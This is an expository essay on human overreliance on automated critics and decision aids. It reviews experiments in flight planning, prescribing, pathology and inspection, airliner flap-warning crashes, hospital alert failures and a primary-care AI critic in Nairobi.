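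The researchers had not expected this. They admit that when they designed the case, they overlooked the uncertainty in the weather much as the pilots with the automatic suggestion did.

Both routes were reasonable in that case, so the sketchers' caution doesn't count as avoiding an error. But drawing the route helped the pilots because it made them look at where the danger was. Proposing first can only protect people from faults that it leads them to look at. Entering a prescription for sildenafil makes a doctor think about the drug and the dose, but it may not make her look at the patient's angina medicine.

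### When the computer's route was good

In the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, the pilots could go north or south of a storm. The southern gap looked attractive, but that route had headwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the wind map.

| What the pilots did | Sketching only | Could request a route | Automatic suggestion |
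|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the program's route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Case 2: took the less efficient southern route | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Case 3: took the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Case 4: took the program's northern route | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The difference in the second case was statistically significant, so the evidence that sketching made pilots less efficient is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it kept them off the bad route. (The fourth case had no clearly right answer, since the northern route was slightly quicker and the southern one kept farther from where the storm was heading.)

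An eight-minute delay is much less serious than flying between two severe thunderstorms. Suppose an airline has 1,000 flights to reroute, ten like the third case and the rest like the second. At the rates in the table, sketching would lead to three fewer poor routes than the automatic version. It would also send 396 flights the slower way, adding about 53 hours of flying, or nearly 18 hours for each poor route avoided.

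An airline might well accept that, depending on how dangerous the poor routes were. But if only one rerouting in 1,000 was like the third case, it would lose about 178 hours for each poor route avoided. The groups were so small that the true figures could be very different, but the rarer the machine's bad recommendations are, the more ordinary help people give up for each one they avoid by working without it.

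### Did the order matter?

The pilots who sketched their own routes had no machine critic. They received figures on fuel, time and altitude but no warnings about faults, so they had no reason to take the absence of a warning as approval. They also never saw the program's bad route. The experiment compares pilots who had access to computer-generated routes with pilots who didn't, so it can't show what happens when pilots propose a route and a machine critic then checks it.

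A later paper by Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) came closer to this question. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder report in *Weasel* that the paper found people seemed less likely to adopt the computer's flawed solution if they had explored the problem themselves before seeing it. Smith, McCoy and Layton also proposed having the computer critique solutions that people had generated, but did not test this.

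The program Weasel helps military analysts work out how an enemy might arrange its forces. An analyst enters assumptions about the enemy's position, resources and behavior, and Weasel lists every arrangement consistent with them. Hayes and colleagues tested it with 18 people from Army or Air Force backgrounds, partly to see whether working first would again protect people from the machine's mistakes.

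Each participant handled three scenarios, using a different method for each. With one method, they wrote their own set of arrangements, saw Weasel's set, and had to choose between the two. With another, they wrote their own set first but could then revise it. With the third, they saw Weasel's set before writing their own.

In one scenario, Weasel's list left out the arrangements in which the enemy defended every possible approach. The experiment is more relevant to silent critics than the flight-planning one because Weasel's users had to notice that something was missing, whereas the pilots could see the bad route on the screen.

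Five participants ended up with the same gap in their answers. Four had worked first and one had seen Weasel's list first, but two of the three methods were human-first. If the scenarios and methods were evenly combined, 12 people worked first on this scenario and six saw the list first. The rates would then be four in 12 and one in six, close to what one would expect if the order made no difference. The experiment therefore did not reproduce the benefit of working first, but it was far too small to rule one out.

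(The paper also gives the number who repeated Weasel's mistake as three of the 18. The figure of five is the one it breaks down by order.)

Only one participant made this mistake when working by hand. If that count is right, at least three of the four who worked first thought of the missing arrangements themselves, then abandoned them after seeing Weasel's list. Some may have done so because they had to choose between two whole sets and thought Weasel's was better overall. Letting people add the machine's ideas to their own might have avoided this, but the paper doesn't break the four down by method.

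Three of the five participants with the gap were experts, although only five of the 18 participants were experts. The numbers are tiny, but the result resembles those for strong writers and the best mammogram readers, who also lost more than weaker performers when the machine missed something.

Two evaluators with Army experience scored the answers, and on average the scores did not fall when Weasel's list was incomplete. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a single risky recommendation, like the eastern route, may be more dangerous than an incomplete list. That seems plausible, because people can add to an incomplete list. But they will do so only if they notice the gap, and an average score may not show that a few people missed it.

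### A critic for blood tests

Smith's laboratory at Ohio State University also tested an actual critic, with medical technologists identifying antibodies in blood. Hospitals need to know which antibodies a patient has because some attack transfused red cells. Over four test cases, technologists with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often than those without decision support.

The critic's knowledge was not fully adequate for one of the four cases. Technologists who had the critic still tended to do better on that case, although this was only a trend. The researchers contrasted this with the difficulty people usually have recovering when a partly automated aid reasons badly.

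This is the most encouraging evidence for human-first critics on a brittle case, but its meaning depends on what the critic did. If the critic was silent about the decisive fault and the technologists found it anyway, the result would suggest that critics don't weaken people's own checking. If it gave a wrong warning and the technologists rejected it, that would show a different kind of independence. If it caught some mistakes and missed others, the improvement might come entirely from the mistakes it caught.

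A critic whose knowledge is incomplete can still be useful. For example, a case might be misdiagnosed in two ways, through an ordinary slip that the critic's rules cover or an unusual trap that they don't. If 30 of 100 technologists working alone make the slip and another 20 fall into the trap, a critic that prevents every slip and has no effect on the trap reduces misdiagnoses from 50 to 20. If its silence reassures ten more people who then fall into the trap, misdiagnoses still drop to 30.

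In this example, the critic makes people miss the unflagged fault 50% more often, yet the overall result looks like a success. A lower misdiagnosis rate on a brittle case therefore can't show that people kept checking for the faults the critic missed. The researchers would have to count those faults separately.

### Committing to an answer before seeing advice

More recent experiments have asked people to record an answer before seeing an AI system's recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this as one of several ways to make people think before accepting advice. Other designs made people wait for the recommendation or click to request it. Together, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong recommendations, compared with simply showing the recommendation and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance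 the most.

The main comparison combined several designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of committing first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested that effect more directly, with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

Committing to an answer first seems to make people harder to persuade, but it may not make them better at telling good advice from bad. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the person or the machine is usually right when they disagree.

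Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree about whether each of 100 findings is present. The AI is right about 60 and the radiologist about 40. If she defers to the AI half the time, regardless of who is right, she gets 50 correct. If committing to her own answer first means she defers only 30 percent of the time, she gets 46.

| | Gives way 50% of the time | Gives way 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
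| Follows the AI when it is wrong | 20 | 12 |
| Rejects the AI when it is right | 30 | 42 |
| Total errors | 50 | 54 |

Her commission errors fall by 40 percent, but she makes more errors overall because she rejects more good advice. If the AI were right in only 40 of the disagreements, the same change would raise her correct answers from 50 to 54. An evaluation that measures only how often people follow bad advice would show a 40 percent improvement in both cases.

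Committing first also doesn't prevent every harmful change of mind. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, all the pathologists made an estimate alone before they saw the AI's, and some still swapped a correct assessment for a wrong one. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's estimate first, so we can't tell how many such changes committing first prevented.

### Faults that the machine doesn't mention

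Most of the evidence for proposing first concerns commission errors. Pilots who never saw the bad route seldom chose it, and people who had to think before accepting advice followed wrong advice less often. These results help in choosing between a critic and a system that recommends an answer, but the experiments mainly measured how people respond to an answer the machine displays.

Sticking to their own answer protects people from a critic's bad advice, but it doesn't help when the critic misses a fault, because the critic then offers no alternative to reject. Its silence may also make them more confident in a wrong answer.

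In the prescribing and mammogram experiments, people also worked before the machine responded, and they missed more of the faults it didn't flag than people working without it did.

Neither experiment fully tests proposing first, because the students hadn't chosen the drugs and the mammogram readers didn't have to record a firm decision before seeing the marks. The experiments on advice don't settle whether proposing first protects people, because someone who is good at resisting wrong suggestions can still be bad at rereading her own work.

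A direct test would have three groups of doctors choose treatments for the same patients. The first group would work without a critic, the second would submit orders to a critic, and the third would have to check their orders and record a final decision before the critic responded. The critic would stay silent on some faulty orders and give no false alarms elsewhere in the case. The researchers would count how many of the unflagged faults remained in each group's orders, with faults that doctors corrected before submitting included in the total. If the third group did as well as the first, recording a decision first would have protected the doctors' checking. If it did no better than the second, the doctors would only have recorded their mistakes earlier.

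Suppose the designers of the flight-planning program had turned it into a critic with the same knowledge and the same limits on turbulence and precipitation. The critic would have compared the sketcher's eastern route with the forecast, found no turbulence or precipitation, and stayed silent. A pilot who proposed the better western route might have received a warning about turbulence.

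## Where do the errors go when the person proposes first?

When the person proposes first, a gap in the program's knowledge leads to an omission error instead of a commission error. For example, a program may be unable to detect that an eastern route between two storms is dangerous. A pilot who accepts that route on the program's recommendation makes a commission error. If he instead draws the route himself and the program gives no warning, he flies between the same storms, but his error is one of omission.

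A human-first design could therefore reduce the number of people who follow bad advice without reducing the number of bad plans. This would happen if people drafted less carefully because they expected a check, didn't review their plan again once the critic stayed silent, or became more confident in a wrong plan because of that silence. Much of the evidence on these effects comes from experiments that had no silent critic.

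### Less care with the draft

Hospitals often have two nurses work out the same drug dose, one after the other. If each misses 30 percent of errors and they work independently, together they miss only 9 percent. They lose some of that benefit if either nurse takes less care because of the other, which would be social loafing. Someone who submits work to a machine critic is like the first nurse, because the machine checks the work afterwards.

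*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested both positions with a task modeled on mammogram reading. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E by moving a small window that sharpened the area beneath it. One image in ten contained an E. Some participants worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, although their computers were not connected.

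In the first experiment, with 60 people, the supposed partners did not see each other's results, and neither the first nor the second inspectors showed any loafing. People working alone found 40 percent of the targets. When Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors into teams, the teams found 71 percent, compared with the about 64 percent that two independent people working at the solo rate would have found.

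In the second experiment, with 57 people, the first inspectors knew that their marks would go to a partner. The second inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from a partner but came from a script. For the first three-quarters of the session, the script marked every target correctly. In the last quarter it marked nothing, although the images contained nine targets.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
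|---|---|---|---|
| Time per image | 7.62 s | 8.89 s | 7.02 s |
| Share of image area inspected | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% |
| Targets found in the last quarter, out of nine | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 |
| False alarms in the whole session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 |

The first inspectors spent significantly longer on each image than the second inspectors. They also spent longer than people working alone, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Cymek suggests they made an effort because a partner would see their work.

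The last quarter of the experiment comes close to testing the effect of a partner's silence. The second inspectors had seen a partner mark every target in 240 images, and then the marks stopped. They still found almost as many targets as people working alone, whereas Skitka's students missed far more unannounced events with a monitor than without one. But each group had only 19 people, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate loss. The solo inspectors also missed nearly two-thirds of these targets, which left less room for the partner's silence to lower the detection rate.

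Other researchers have found loafing among second checkers. Cymek reports that in *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997), people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. Cymek and Dietrich Manzey later had people inspect chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw a highly reliable partner's decisions checked much less than people working alone and found fewer defects.

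First checkers didn't slacken in either of the chemical experiments. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) reports the same for people who looked for flaws in ultrasonic images of a copper component. Those who expected someone else to repeat the inspection worked as hard as those who worked alone. Bertović also told some second inspectors that their predecessor was very experienced, expecting them to relax. The dissertation reports that they did better, but Cymek later summarized the result as no difference in the number of flaws found. Either way, they did not relax, perhaps because they could see that the predecessor had found only 66 percent of the flaws.

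In five experiments, people who went first put in as much effort as people working alone. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that people get careless whenever they know a check will follow.

A machine critic differs from a human partner in two ways that could matter. It can't think badly of someone who misses an obvious target, as a partner may, although a supervisor might read its log. It can also give people a chance to fix their mistakes. The first inspectors never got their images back, but a doctor whose order triggers a warning can usually correct it in seconds, so a careless draft does her little harm if the critic catches the mistake.

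People make less effort when they share a task and nobody will judge their individual work. In Cymek's 2018 study *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people supervised an automated system either alone or alongside a partner. Those who had a partner and expected no individual feedback cross-checked the system less and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Their combined results were no better than one person's. Those who had a partner but expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, and their teams had an advantage. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes similar loafing, which decreased when people expected feedback.

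It isn't clear whether a doctor treats a critic more like a colleague who will judge her draft or like an anonymous teammate. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied people who worked with a machine, but a robot inspected the circuit boards before the person did. In the prescribing experiment, where students went first, they made no more copying slips with the critic on than with it off. If drafts did get worse with a critic, the doctor and the critic could together miss as many faults as the doctor used to miss alone.

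### The missing second look

A careful draft doesn't guarantee a careful final check. A doctor without a critic may reread each order before signing it. With a critic, it makes sense to submit the order first and reread it afterwards, since a warning might make her change it anyway. When no warning appears, the order looks finished, so she signs it without rereading, although she never decided to give up that check.

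The prescribing logs fit this account, because students rarely opened the reference page for a drug that the critic missed. But those students had also just dealt with a false alert. A recent experiment on self-diagnosis had no false alerts and measured what people did after a machine agreed with them.

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people short descriptions of patients' symptoms. For each patient, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a spoken recommendation, supposedly from an AI symptom checker, and chose again. The researchers had scripted the recommendations so that each person heard four that agreed with their choice and four that contradicted it.

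| | The voice agreed | The voice disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the diagnosis | 4 of 324 trials (1.2%) | 148 of 324 trials (45.7%) |
| Average time to the final choice | 2.7 s | 6.0 s |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |

In 2.7 seconds, a person can do little more than select the same answer again. This suggests that people didn't reconsider their answers, but the timer started only after the recommendation finished, so it excluded any rethinking they did while listening.

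The experiment also lacked a condition in which people answered twice and heard nothing in between. Perhaps they would have answered just as quickly the second time, and changed their minds just as rarely, as they did after hearing agreement. If so, the agreement did not stop anyone from reconsidering. That condition would have shown what agreement does, but it would have measured the effect of a critic's silence only if people believed that a critic was checking their answers.

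### A wrong plan that hardens

Average confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42 on the seven-point scale when the voice agreed, but barely changed when it disagreed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to give more weight to information that supports their existing beliefs.

The tiny average drop in confidence after disagreement is a little misleading because it combines two opposite changes. People who kept their diagnosis became less confident, by 0.36 points. People who switched were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one, by 0.24 points. The people whose confidence the voice shook most had probably switched, so disagreement may affect confidence more than the 0.36-point drop suggests.

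Becoming more confident when someone agrees with you can also be sensible. Suppose a person chooses the right diagnosis 70 percent of the time. If a machine agrees with 70 percent of her right answers and 15 percent of her wrong ones, its agreement should raise her confidence to 92 percent. If it tends to make the same mistakes she does and agrees with half of her wrong answers, its agreement justifies only 77 percent. She can't tell from the agreement which kind of machine she has. The self-diagnosis experiment can't show whether people became too confident, because the researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct.

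In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) used pathology experts' estimates to study "false confirmation", in which a machine's error reinforces a person's own. The experts had estimated the share of tumor cells in 20 tissue images alone, then again two weeks later with the AI's estimate on the screen. Their estimates could be compared with correct answers.

Rosbach and colleagues treated each aided estimate as a mixture of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. They compared cases where the AI had made nearly the same mistake as the expert with cases where their estimates differed by more than 15 percentage points.

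| | AI shared the expert's mistake | AI differed from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight of the expert's earlier estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Confidence on a five-point scale | 3.87 | 3.24 |
| Number of estimates | 78 | 139 |

The experts seem to have relied more on the AI when it shared their mistake, and they were more confident in the result. The confidence ratings are easier to interpret than the reliance, because a statistical model can hardly separate the influence of the expert's estimate from that of the AI's when the two are close together. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the weights such a model assigns to a person and an adviser are hard to interpret when both draw on the same information.

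The comparison also included only cases in which the expert's final estimate was wrong. It therefore leaves out every expert who saw the AI repeat a mistake and corrected it anyway, so it can't show how often false confirmation led experts to keep an error. The two-week gap also makes the setup different from a human-first critic. The experts saw the AI's number while they were making a fresh estimate, rather than submitting an estimate and then learning that the machine agreed.

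Rosbach and colleagues also describe an experiment by Rosenbacke in which physicians judged the risk of recurring ear infections with help from an AI. Almost none of them revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. But most physicians might have kept their diagnoses anyway, so we can't attribute all of those errors to the AI's agreement.

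Applying these results to a silent critic requires a further assumption, because silence isn't the same as agreement. The voice in the self-diagnosis experiment named the diagnosis and gave reasons for it, such as the symptoms having started right after a large meal. The pathologists saw a number close to the one they had given. A critic that stays silent about a prescription gives the doctor no reasons and no answer to compare with her own. She may hardly notice the silence, and if so, it can't raise her confidence much.

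But a doctor who knows that the software checks every order may take a blank screen as agreement. This probably changes her confidence in the same direction as spoken agreement would, but by less. These experiments did not measure the effect.

### Recording a decision first

Alberdi and colleagues worry that making readers log a provisional decision before they see the prompts could add time pressure. They also worry that many of the extra misses could remain even if logging led readers to search as thoroughly as they would without prompts. This could happen if the prompts had mainly raised the amount of evidence that readers wanted before acting on their own.

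Suppose an aid fails to mark 100 cancers. Readers working without it notice 70 of them and recall 60 of those women, so they miss 40 cancers. With the aid, they notice only 50 and recall 30, so they miss 70. If they log a decision before seeing the aid's marks, they notice 70 again but still recall only three-fifths of the women whose cancers they notice. They now recall 42 and miss 58, so logging first removes 12 of the 30 extra misses, even though an eye tracker would show them searching as well as they did without the aid.

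In the breast-screening procedure, readers could add a recall after seeing the prompts but could not drop one. If their first decisions were logged, a reader in doubt might therefore enter "no recall" and wait for the prompts. If no prompt appeared, her entry would look like an independent judgment, even though she had left the decision to the machine.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) lends some support to the concern about extra work. In this experiment, 2,784 people extracted greenhouse gas figures from company reports with the help of AI suggestions, and they were less likely to correct the AI when a correction took additional effort. Participants saw the AI's suggestion first, so the experiment doesn't test provisional decisions, but it does suggest that even a worthwhile step can lead people to do less of the checking it was meant to encourage.

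### What the author of a plan knows

The best argument on the other side is that people who build a plan know its weak points. Suppose a doctor chooses a dose on the assumption that the patient's kidneys work normally, although the last blood test is a year old. The critic compares the dose with the record and finds nothing wrong. Because the doctor worked out the dose herself, she knows that it depends on the old test, which she might not have known if she had accepted a recommended dose. Checking that one assumption takes little effort. The pilots who drew their own routes had a similar advantage when they zoomed in on the storms to choose the next leg.

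Some evidence suggests that people who are surer of their own work rely less on a machine. *Stuck on Suggestions*, by Rosbach and colleagues, reports that pathologists relied less on the AI when they had more experience or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. But this finding concerns advice shown on a screen. When software failed to mark something, the performance of the strong writers and the best mammogram readers fell more than that of the weaker ones, so being good at the task doesn't seem to protect people from these omissions in the same way.

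Knowing a plan's weak points also helps only with faults that the author suspects. The doctor who prescribed sildenafil to a man with angina never thought about his other medicine, so she had no reason to check it. Even when a doctor does suspect a problem, as with the kidneys, she has to realize that the critic's silence doesn't rule it out. If she knows that the software can't check whether an old test is still accurate, she will probably order a new one, but if she thinks it would have flagged a problem, she may sign without one.

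### An experiment that would decide

To find out whether the errors move, researchers would have to compare the same faults when the person proposes first, when the machine proposes first, and when there is no machine. People who make their own plans make different mistakes, so each case would need an obvious treatment that something in the patient's record makes dangerous. The researchers would first measure how many doctors choose that treatment unaided.

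The machine would have rules for only a known share of the traps. When it lacked a rule, it would recommend the dangerous treatment to doctors in the machine-first group, and it would stay silent when a doctor in the human-first group entered that treatment. Both groups would therefore face the same missing rules. Doctors in the unaided group would also submit a draft and could then revise it, which would provide a baseline for the effect of a second look.

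The table shows how invented results might look for every 100 traps that the machine does not cover.

| Group | Faulty drafts | Corrected after submission | Faulty final orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Human-first, drafts less careful | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| Human-first, second look mostly skipped | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Human-first, both | 60 | 6 | 54 |

If the machine-first group ended with 54 faulty orders and the human-first group with 35, proposing first would have removed the errors that the machine caused. If both groups ended with 54, proposing first would only have replaced errors of commission with errors of omission. Counting only commission errors would make the human-first design look like a complete success in either case, because nobody in that group followed a bad recommendation.

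The researchers could test whether a critic's silence makes doctors more committed to a wrong plan by showing every doctor the decisive fact after the final order, perhaps in a note from a pharmacist. If doctors whose critic had stayed silent were slower to change a faulty order than unaided doctors with the same faulty order, that would be evidence that silence has this effect. The researchers could also show half of the human-first group a blank screen and the other half the words "no problems found" to compare the effects of silence and explicit agreement.

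Such an experiment would have to be large. It would need about 375 uncovered traps per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 35 and 45 faulty orders per 100. Forty doctors with ten each would reach that number, but would probably still be too few, because one doctor's answers tend to resemble each other. If the critic caught 80 percent of the traps, each doctor would have to face 50 to meet ten that it missed, plus enough ordinary patients to keep the traps from standing out. The researchers could save time by having the critic miss half of the traps, but the doctors might then notice how poor it was and check more than they would with a good one.

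## What has happened where silent critics are in daily use?

In an experiment, researchers decide which faults the critic will miss, so they can count how many of those faults people catch. In daily use, nobody has a list of the faults the critic missed, and a fault that both the critic and the person overlook may leave no record. The evidence about daily use comes mainly from accident investigations and, more recently, from two large medical studies that logged what an AI critic would have shown to people working without it.

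### Two airliners with their flaps up

An airliner extends flaps and slats from its wings to get enough lift for takeoff. The pilots set them while taxiing and confirm the setting with a checklist. A warning system then acts as a critic, sounding an alarm if the pilots apply takeoff power with the flaps or slats in the wrong position and otherwise staying silent.

On August 16, 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255, a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted, and the takeoff warning did not sound. The aircraft struck a light pole and crashed, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) gives the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist to make sure the flaps and slats were extended. It lists the loss of electrical power to the warning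 system as a contributing factor.

The NTSB traced the warning system's loss of power to a single circuit breaker but could not determine what had happened there. In *Northwest 255 at DTW*, Board member John Lauber (1989) gives three possibilities: the breaker failed internally, an electrical surge tripped it, or someone pulled it. The system had apparently been working about two hours earlier, when a pilot in the cockpit's spare seat heard it call out "flaps, flaps" as the aircraft taxied in at Saginaw.

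The crew had little chance of noticing that the warning was not working. Just before takeoff they ran a short final checklist that included the panel of warning lights. One of those lights was meant to show that the warning system had failed, but the light evidently did not come on when the system lost power, because the NTSB later recommended modifying the aircraft so that it would.

The crew also could not tell from the warning's silence whether it worked. Suppose crews forget the flaps on one takeoff in 10,000. A working warning is then silent on 9,999 takeoffs and a broken one on all 10,000, so a crew can fly for years without finding out which they have unless they test it. According to AOPA's *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents*, Northwest required crews to test the warning when they first received an aircraft. This crew had presumably done so in Minneapolis and did not have to repeat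 the test in Detroit.

### Did the crew rely on the warning?

The NTSB established that the crew skipped the checklist and that the warning system had no electrical power. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB did not claim that the crew skipped the checklist because they expected a warning.

Lauber's account suggests more ordinary reasons. As the aircraft began to taxi, the first officer switched to a weather broadcast and a flight attendant brought the captain a head count. The controller had also assigned them a runway that their takeoff figures didn't cover, so the first officer had to look up whether the aircraft was too heavy for it, and the captain missed a turn. By the time the pilots had dealt with all this, they were well past the point where they normally set the flaps.

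The silence could not have reassured them during the taxi, because the warning only operates once the engines reach takeoff power. About 37 seconds passed between then and the first officer's call to raise the nose. In that time the captain discovered that the thrust computer had not been set, another item on the checklist they had skipped. Neither pilot realized what this implied. Lauber attributes this to people's general reluctance to give up a belief, in this case that everything was normal. The missing alarm may have supported that belief, but nothing on the cockpit recording shows that it did.

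The pilots could still have become less strict about checklists over the years because they knew they had a warning as a backup, much like the hospital prescribers who expected their software to step in. Lauber leans toward this view, writing that "people develop a genuine dependency on such systems when they are available". This was his own opinion, given in a talk, and the NTSB did not adopt it as a finding. His evidence is that the warning had probably saved many other pilots, including a Boeing 737 crew who reported forgetting their flaps within a few weeks of the Detroit crash.

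Those rescues show that pilots forget the flaps and that warnings catch the mistake, but not that having a warning makes pilots forget more often. Testing that would require knowing how often crews forgot the flaps on similar aircraft without a warning, and an investigation that starts from a crash can't provide that rate.

### The same accident twenty-one years later

On August 20, 2008, Spanair flight 5022, another MD-82, crashed on takeoff from Madrid. Its flaps and slats were retracted, and no warning had sounded. The crew had already abandoned one departure because of an abnormally high temperature reading, returned for repairs, and taxied out again after an hour's delay (Lacagnina, 2012, drawing on the official report).

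Spain's accident investigation commission, the CIAIAC, found that the crew did not set the flaps and missed several chances to notice. According to the findings reproduced by BAAA, an archive of air accidents, they did not cross-check the lever or the indicator lights, and they left the flaps out of the takeoff briefing. They made a last visual check, but the commission concluded that it "was not a real check" of the flaps and slats as the cockpit instruments displayed them.

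That last check resembles the case of the medical students who opened the right reference page and still prescribed the dangerous drug. A pilot who has set the flaps before every previous takeoff may well see them as set because he expects them to be. It is again conjecture whether these pilots would have looked harder in an aircraft with no warning system. The commission named the missing warning as a contributing factor, along with crew coordination too poor to keep the pilots to their procedures after unscheduled interruptions. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the commission could not reliably establish why the warning had failed.

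An earlier incident on Lanzarote shows one way a takeoff warning can fail to sound. The CIAIAC found that a crew there had also taken off with flaps and slats retracted and heard nothing. The warning works only on the ground, and a tripped circuit breaker had made the aircraft's systems behave as if it were already flying. The crew later had trouble finding the breaker, which maintenance staff had used so often that the white band marking it as tripped had turned gray.

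After the Detroit crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration required crews to test the warning before every takeoff, according to AOPA. The Irish Times' *Spanair crash initial findings reveal wing flaps failed to deploy on take-off* reports that the manufacturer also advised airlines to test it, but that this advice was not binding. Spanair had its pilots test the warning before the first flight of the day and when crews changed. The crew of the flight that crashed had tested it in Barcelona that morning, more than four hours before first trying to leave Madrid.

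### Hospital alerts that stop

A hospital's prescribing software contains many rules, and any one of them can fail while the rest keep working. In 2016 Adam Wright and colleagues described two such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to test thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. It stopped working after the drug's internal code changed in another system. The other alert, a reminder to screen children for lead, stopped after someone accidentally edited its rule. Both failures went unnoticed for long periods.

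Wright's group concluded that malfunctions in clinical decision support systems (CDSSs) are widespread and probably far more frequent than earlier work suggested. In a passage quoted in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, they add that hospitals' testing, monitoring and feedback are "inadequate to detect CDSS malfunctions before they reach users".

*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, a later paper by Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), describes nine malfunctions from a range of healthcare organizations that involved the route by which a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or on the skin. A common cause was that a rule counted forms of a drug that don't spread through the body. This can produce both false alarms and misses. For example, a rule that looks for patients who lack a certain medicine could miss a patient who has only a cream containing it.

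A doctor who sees a few amiodarone patients a year would be unlikely to notice that a reminder had stopped appearing. The hospital could notice by counting how often each alert fires across all its doctors, but a sudden drop to zero is much easier to spot if the alert normally fires 50 times a day than if it fires twice a month.

These failures could in principle supply the baseline that the air accidents lack. A hospital could compare how many amiodarone patients went without a thyroid test before the alert existed, while it worked, and after it silently failed. Suppose doctors forgot 30 percent of the tests before the alert and 10 percent with it. A return to 30 percent after it failed would mean the hospital had lost only the benefit of the alert, while a rise to 45 percent would mean the doctors had come to depend on it. The hospital would have to allow for other changes, such as new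 doctors or guidelines. Wright's group set out to find and explain malfunctions, not to make this comparison.

### Green, yellow and red in Nairobi

AI Consult is a much broader critic than an interaction check because it reviews the whole visit. It is used at clinics run by Penda Health, a primary care network in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. When a clinician finishes typing in a field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, OpenAI's GPT-4o examines everything entered so far and returns one of three signals.

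A red signal opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on. A yellow one appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. A green one means the model flagged no concerns, and appears only as a checkmark. An early version had no checkmark, and clinicians waited after each step in case a warning was coming. Penda added it so that they could move on. The checkmark shows that the critic is running, which a blank screen could not, but it also makes the result easier to mistake for approval.

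*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half its clinicians the tool. Physicians who did not know which group a visit came from then rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

During the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Based on these reductions and the absolute differences that Korom and colleagues report, we can calculate that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 per 100 visits and treatment errors from about 57 to 49. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* suggests that the unusually high starting rates, together with a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors, may have inflated the reductions.

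### What passed as green

Korom and colleagues also sorted the rated visits by the last signal the tool returned.

| Last signal | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

A green signal is therefore fairly weak evidence that the work is sound. The physicians saw errors in one in five of the diagnoses and one in three of the treatment plans that the tool passed. Some of these errors are debatable. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance about whether it contained an error, so even a perfect critic would have passed some work that one of them faulted.

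To tell whether the checkmark made clinicians careless, someone would have to compare these rates with the error rates of unaided clinicians in cases where the tool would have shown green. The data for this exist because AI Consult also ran in the background for clinicians who didn't have it, in what Penda called shadow mode, and recorded the signals it would have shown. But the table appears to combine the two groups.

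Splitting the table by group would not be enough, because clinicians with the tool can correct their work until the signal turns green. Suppose that 40 of every 100 unaided visits end with a hidden green signal, and eight of those 40 (20 percent) contain an error. With the tool, the same 40 visits might end in green with the same eight errors, and another 20 might turn green after clinicians correct their work in response to a warning. If seven of those 20 still contain an error, the error rate under green is 15 in 60, or 25 percent. The higher rate would wrongly suggest that the green signal had done harm.

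Comparing visits in which the *first* signal was green would be fairer, but the groups might still differ, because the tool changed what clinicians first wrote. The share of visits in which at least one first signal was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who had the tool, while it stayed between 45 and 50 percent among the others. This is the best evidence from daily use against the worry that people draft less carefully when they expect a check, but it covers only faults that the tool flags. Clinicians could have learned to avoid red signals while taking no more care, or even less, over everything else.

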